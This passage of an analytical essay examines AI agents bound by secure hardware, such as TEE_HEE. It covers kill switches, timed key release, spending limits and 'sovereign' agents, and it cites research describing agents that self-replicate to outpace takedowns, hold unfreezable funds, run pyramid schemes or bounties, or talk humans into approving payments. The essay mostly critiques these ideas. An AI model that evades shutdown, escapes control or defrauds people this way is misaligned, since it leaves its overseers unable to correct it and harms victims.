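If the seller forgets, every customer looks new, and the best price is 0.5 on both days. Half of customers buy twice, so average revenue rises to 0.5. The seller gains because customers no longer have to hide how much they want the item.

The paper stops at revenue. Total surplus is the value that customers get from the items, before subtracting what they pay:

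$$\text{remembering: }\int_{0.6}^{1}2v\,dv+\int_{0.3}^{0.6}v\,dv=0.64+0.135=0.775$$

$$\text{forgetting: }\int_{0.5}^{1}2v\,dv=0.75$$

| | Seller remembers | Seller forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Customers' surplus | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Total surplus | 0.775 | 0.75 |

When the seller can make a binding promise, the seller gains 0.05 and customers lose 0.075. No customer is better off, and everyone with a value above 0.3 is worse off. A customer with a value of 0.4 could buy on the second day from a seller who remembers, but can't buy at all from one who forgets.

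### Binding behaviour without ownership

Schlegel and Sun's most practical example is account delegation. You go on holiday and want a friend to watch your messages in case a parent falls ill, but not to read everything else. With the pill, the friend could handle the urgent messages and forget the rest. An AI email filter with a limited-use token could do much the same, and the paper describes such delegation as already feasible.

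On 10 November 2024, five days before the Devcon talk on forgetting, Sun gave a solo talk in Bangkok called "Physical Unclonable Functions for Socially Unpredictable Humans". Flashbots Collective's *TEE.salon DevCon Bangkok Edition* (2024) describes it as a talk about social games built on TEEs, with *Inception*, *Severance* and *Paycheck* as analogies. In *Severance* and *Paycheck*, workers can't remember what they did at work.

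The magic show was a working version of account delegation. Twitter's permission screen requested broad access to volunteers' accounts, although the show needed only one tweet from each. Sun and colleagues kept the access tokens in a TEE and used a counter on a blockchain to prevent a second tweet. These measures restricted the organisers and left the volunteers in control.

An AI doesn't need to own anything for itself in any of these cases. Kim's box has to carry out Kim's instruction in a way Don can verify, but the winnings can still go to Kim. Wyse and colleagues have in mind agents that act for a person and put that person's interests first. Their example is someone who shares banking details with an agent and doesn't want it to give the money to charity.

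A reasonable argument for going further is that if Ana can empty her agent's wallet at any moment, nobody should rely on the agent's promise to pay. But Ana only has to give up the power to break that particular promise. Suppose her agent agrees to buy a dataset for $50. A contract can lock up $50 until Friday, pay the seller if the data arrives, and otherwise return the money to Ana. The seller is as safe as if the agent owned the $50, and Ana still controls the rest of the wallet.

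Longer promises require people to give up more control over the agent. Sun and colleagues write that partial control of an account was enough for a low-stakes magic show, and that they might consider full control where more is at stake. An agent that promised to run a service for ten years would need hosting money that its developer couldn't withdraw, though a fund that pays the bill each month could provide it. TEE_HEE went beyond what any of these promises would need, because it had sole control of a wallet without owing anyone anything. Even the small restriction on Ana has a drawback, since she can't cancel the purchase before Friday if her agent agreed to it by mistake.

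## Human oversight and the safety objections

TEE_HEE's developers kept more control over the agent than their talk of freedom suggests. They programmed it to print its account passwords to a debug log seven days after launch. The administrator could then take the X account back or hand it to another AI. The agent also ran on a single machine, and the developers wrote in their post for Nous Research that they could "simply pull the power plug".

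Cutting the power would have stopped the agent without recovering anything. The timer was part of the agent's own program, so a developer who cut the power on day three might have lost the X account permanently, unless the program had saved the passwords in a form it could read after a restart. As described, the timer released the account passwords but not the wallet's key, so any money in the wallet would probably have been lost along with the machine.

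The timer also ran for a fixed time, regardless of what the agent was doing. At one post every 30 minutes, TEE_HEE could publish 336 posts before its developers could log in and delete one.

The same authors complain that watching other AI accounts is like watching a tightrope walker who wears safety ropes. They want "the AI Philippe Petit", after the man who walked a wire between New York's twin towers. They also write that AIs should have the right to refuse demands that conflict with their own interests. But their seven-day timer is itself a safety measure, and the design they describe has nothing equivalent to a right of refusal. The timer is better evidence of what the six authors thought prudent than their rhetoric is, because they built it. Caution may not have been their only motive, since they describe the timer under the heading "Safety and Upgradeability".

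### Oversight in the 2023 paper

A year earlier, Sun and colleagues had argued that most approaches to AI coordination and safety presume policy and regulation, which they call "insufficient and too slow" for games that mix humans and algorithms. They say regulation has failed to align algorithmic agents in financial markets and advertising auctions. For advertising, they cite the US Justice Department's 2023 lawsuit against Google. The example is odd because a lawsuit shows that enforcers acted late, not that they were unable to act.

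They propose commitment devices to fill the gap, and suggest that these "could be pivotal in monitoring and verifying agents' policies". A policy here is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Agents that train together can settle on conventions that nobody else understands. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Two copies of an AI might come to use a hint about colour to mean "play your third card", which would fail with a human partner who didn't know the convention. If a device could prove which policy an agent runs, others could check for such conventions before relying on the agent.

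The paper also compares two ways of keeping a committed agent honest. One is to prove cryptographically that it did what it promised, and the other is to watch it and punish cheating. Most working systems used punishment because proofs took a lot of computation. Punishment fails when a single betrayal earns far more than the penalty, and the paper mentions a $20 million loss of this kind. The same problem would arise with an AI agent that has posted a $1,000 deposit and has a chance to take $1 million.

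All of this would help people know what an agent will do. The paper is about agents and mediators cheating one another, and it proposes no way to change an agent's policy after the agent has committed to a bad one.

### Lending an account

Teleport, a Flashbots project Sun has also worked on, leaves a person in control of the account. It uses protected hardware to keep a program within limits set by the account's owner, whereas TEE_HEE used such hardware to keep people out of an agent's account.

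The *TEE.CEO* hackathon project offered a Teleport interface alongside its AI characters. One character was meant to collect 100 delegated tweets for "flashmob events", using single-use permissions. It ran on Intel TDX alongside TEE_HEE. So within about two months of TEE_HEE's launch, some of the same people were running one AI that had its own account and another that used other people's accounts. The announcement doesn't credit any of its seven contributors with particular features, so it is weak evidence of what Sun thinks about delegation.

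Sun returned to the subject on 20 June 2025, co-hosting a design session on OAuth3 with Andrew Miller at a meeting about secure hardware in San Francisco. OAuth is the standard that lets one website act on your account at another without learning your password, and OAuth3 is an attempt to adapt the idea for AI agents. The session shows that Sun was still interested in delegation nearly eight months after TEE_HEE, but not that Sun had come to prefer it.

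Delegation limits harm but does not prevent it. A program with permission to post one tweet can still use that tweet to libel someone. The owner can delete the tweet and refuse to lend the account again, but by then people may have read it.

### Binding an agent and correcting it

An agent's promise is credible when nobody can revise it, but that also means nobody can correct the agent if it is faulty. Hu and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for anyone who deploys an agent on tamper-proof infrastructure. A kill switch brings back the human control that the design was meant to remove, but without one, people can't step in when the model misbehaves.

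How much this matters depends on the design. Suppose Ana launches an agent with $20,000 to buy datasets, and a bug makes it pay a fraudster $100 an hour from the start. The table shows her losses under three designs.

| Design | Ana notices after 12 hours | Ana is away for the first week |
|---|---|---|
| No override | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Agent's key released to Ana after seven days | $16,800 | $16,800 |
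| Ana keeps the money and the agent may spend $500 a day | $500 | $3,500 |

With no override, noticing the bug early doesn't help Ana, and the money runs out after 200 hours. If she can switch off the machine after 12 hours, the fraudster gets only $1,200. But if the machine held the only copy of the key, nobody can reach the other $18,800, so Ana still loses all the money.

Under timed recovery, her loss depends on when the bug appears. If it starts a day before the release, she loses $2,400. Sellers also know the release date, so they can rely on the agent's independence for a week at most. After that, its owner can empty the wallet.

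Of the three designs, the spending limit protects Ana best and sellers least, because she can withdraw the money before they are paid. Locking up the payment for each purchase until the data arrives would solve this problem for small deals. Ana has little reason to consider the other two designs unless a promise is large or lasts for years.

### What developers of these agents report

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. They found participants by emailing known developers and through referrals. The study is therefore good evidence of why people build these agents, but much weaker evidence of how often the agents cause harm, because they did not set out to interview people the agents had harmed.

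The main motive was distrust of people. One developer said users trust an agent with their money because no human holds the keys that would let them sell everything. But many of the problems that followed surprised the developers. One said that agents on his app had published material that broke community norms, and nobody could delete it. Another pointed out that it is very hard to prove that a stopped agent won't start up again elsewhere.

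Participants also described ways of stopping agents. One said that most of today's agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or model access. Another had added an automatic kill switch to Spore.fun, the project whose agents launch tokens and breed. The server stops running any agent whose market value falls for two weeks.

That rule is a poor safety test, because an agent making money from fraud would pass it. But it suggests a way around part of the dilemma. An automatic rule can stop an agent without letting anyone interfere at will, and if the rule is part of the attested program, the agent's trading partners can check in advance when it will apply. However, such a rule catches only the failures its designers thought of.

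### Harm that outlasts the agent

A spending limit does little against an agent that can cause great harm while spending little. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2026) imagine an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The agent publishes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract can keep attracting victims after the owner shuts the agent down, because in most cases nobody can remove it.

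This position paper offers arguments but no experiment. It traces the new dangers to the same features that attract people to blockchains. Nobody can easily block or reverse a payment, and addresses don't reveal who is behind them. Contracts also pay out automatically, which helps an agent recruit strangers who have no reason to trust it. The agent in the example could bet on a politician's death and then publish a bounty for the killing. Juels has worked in the field himself and co-wrote the 2020 paper that Sun and colleagues cite for the concept of MEV.

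The companies that issue the major stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar, can freeze them selectively, so an agent that holds stablecoins is easier to stop than one that holds ether, Ethereum's own currency, as TEE_HEE did. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into cash can also demand identification, although there are ways to avoid the strict ones. Marino and Juels acknowledge that stablecoins can be frozen, but they overstate the case when they write elsewhere that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen.

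They recommend testing agents before giving them wallets, and adding spending limits, transactions that require several signatures, and kill switches for the contracts that agents write. These safeguards often have to be in place before the agent gets access. They also suggest requiring human approval for unusual payments, but warn that agents may learn to persuade people to approve payments without checking them.

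### Who could stop a sovereign agent?

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who can intervene when something has to stop. They use "infrastructural hardness" for the degree to which the systems beneath an agent resist any one party's attempt to shut it down. They divide those systems into six layers:

- cables and data centres
- internet protocols
- the blockchain
- a marketplace of independently owned computers
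- the protected hardware
- the agent itself

They argue that the operator of each layer has a legitimate reason not to answer for what happens in the layers above it. A cable company can't read encrypted traffic, and someone who rents out a protected processor can't see what it is computing. The agent makes the decisions, but no court can fine or imprison it. They conclude that the usual kinds of oversight, including human approval, platform moderation and audits, are "categorically inapplicable".

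That conclusion is too strong. An agent is only as hard to stop as the weakest layer it depends on. By that measure, TEE_HEE was very easy to stop, because it relied on one machine, one social media company and one supplier of model access. Remote attestation also makes some auditing possible.

Hu and Rong also describe Spore.fun as nearly as sovereign as an agent can be, and say its developers can't terminate its agents. The developer in the earlier interview study described an automatic switch that stops them. Both accounts can be true if no human controls the switch, but in that case the developers still had a say, before launch, in when agents stop.

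The six layers also leave out the person who launched the agent. Someone who releases the handbrake of a car on a hill is responsible for the crash even if they can't stop the car. One developer in the interview study argued similarly that his team remained legally responsible for what its agent did because the team controlled whether the agent kept running, even though it hadn't created the agent's token. The layers explain why victims may struggle to find the person responsible.

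### Agents that pay their own way

If an agent can pay for its own computing, its owner can no longer stop it by ceasing to pay. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out four levels on the way to full independence. At Level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and expects to earn at least what it spends:

$$E[R]\ge C_{\text{op}}$$

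Here $R$ is its revenue over some period and $C_{\text{op}}$ is the cost of running it, including model access, servers, fees and failed attempts. Its host can still switch it off. A Level 3 agent gets round this by renting new servers and copying itself to them, and it survives as long as new copies appear faster than anyone can remove them:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}}>\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

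If three copies appear each day and two disappear, there will be 30 more after a month. Removals may speed up because a growing population of copies attracts attention, but a Level 4 agent can rewrite its own strategies and tools when platforms change their defences.

TEE_HEE had its own wallet, but its developers supplied the machine and the model access, so for the purpose of shutting it down, it was still at Level 1. Its dependence on them may be easier to remove than it looks, since Qu and colleagues note that OpenRouter, which supplied its model, accepts cryptocurrency.

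Their evidence that agents can support themselves is mixed. They cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite tests in which agents earn more than they cost, but most of those tests give the agent one isolated task at a time. An agent supporting itself would have to keep finding work while platforms tried to ban it and strangers tried to trick it into sending them money.

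They expect that an agent rewarded for revenue may drift into spam or fraud if crime pays better, and they think alignment training makes this less likely but does not rule it out. They write that financial incentives, changing conditions and imperfect oversight may keep pushing an agent towards the limits of what is allowed over a long deployment.

Qu and colleagues suggest making an agent's funds available for courts to freeze or seize, while keeping the people who deploy it or profit from it liable. They warn that full legal personhood could shield those people. But they write that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. Seizure would therefore work only if the agent held assets that an issuer can freeze, or its developers had built in a way for courts to reach the wallet.

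### Whether an AI should own assets

The safety case against AI ownership is that money helps with almost any goal, including harmful ones. Marino and Juels argue that the ability to control cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, like the ability to acquire resources. METR, which evaluates AI models, already includes setting up a Bitcoin wallet in its tests of whether models could replicate themselves.

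Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues for the opposite policy in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi reasons that an AI with no rights has nothing to lose by revolting, while one with wages and savings would risk losing them. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips.

In an AXRP interview, *48* (2026), he illustrates this with Alaska. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, which he puts at about a trillion dollars. They don't, partly because each would fear being next. He thinks advanced AIs would leave human property alone for the same reason.

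The host, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could adopt a rule of taking property only from those who produce nothing, which would include humans. Assadi replies that today's productive AI will also be obsolete one day, so it has reason to oppose that rule. He asks why, if AIs could always be upgraded instead, humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answers that people can probably alter an AI's workings in ways that they can't alter a human brain. Assadi's argument depends on AIs expecting to lose out eventually, and neither speaker can show that they will.

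Assadi isn't defending agents like TEE_HEE. He says it doesn't make sense to give property rights to current AIs such as Claude 4.5 Opus, and would reserve them for AIs whose goals stay consistent across contexts. He also means rights within a legal system that humans and AIs share. An agent whose property is whatever it can defend with a secret key depends less on that system, although it would still need a working economy to spend its money in.

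The same difficulty affects a narrower proposal to make agents with no reachable person behind them hold assets, so that they have something to lose when they cause harm. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) mentions creators in countries such as North Korea, shell companies that can't pay claims, and chains of agents too long to trace. According to Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, such a scheme can work only if the agent remains the same identifiable entity over time, it cares a lot about money, and the courts have a realistic way of taking its assets.

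TEE_HEE's account and key gave it an identity of sorts, though its developers could have changed the model behind them in a later version. Nothing suggests that it valued money. Its wallet fails the last condition by design, because the developers had never seen the key and so could not have handed over the ether if a court had ordered them to.
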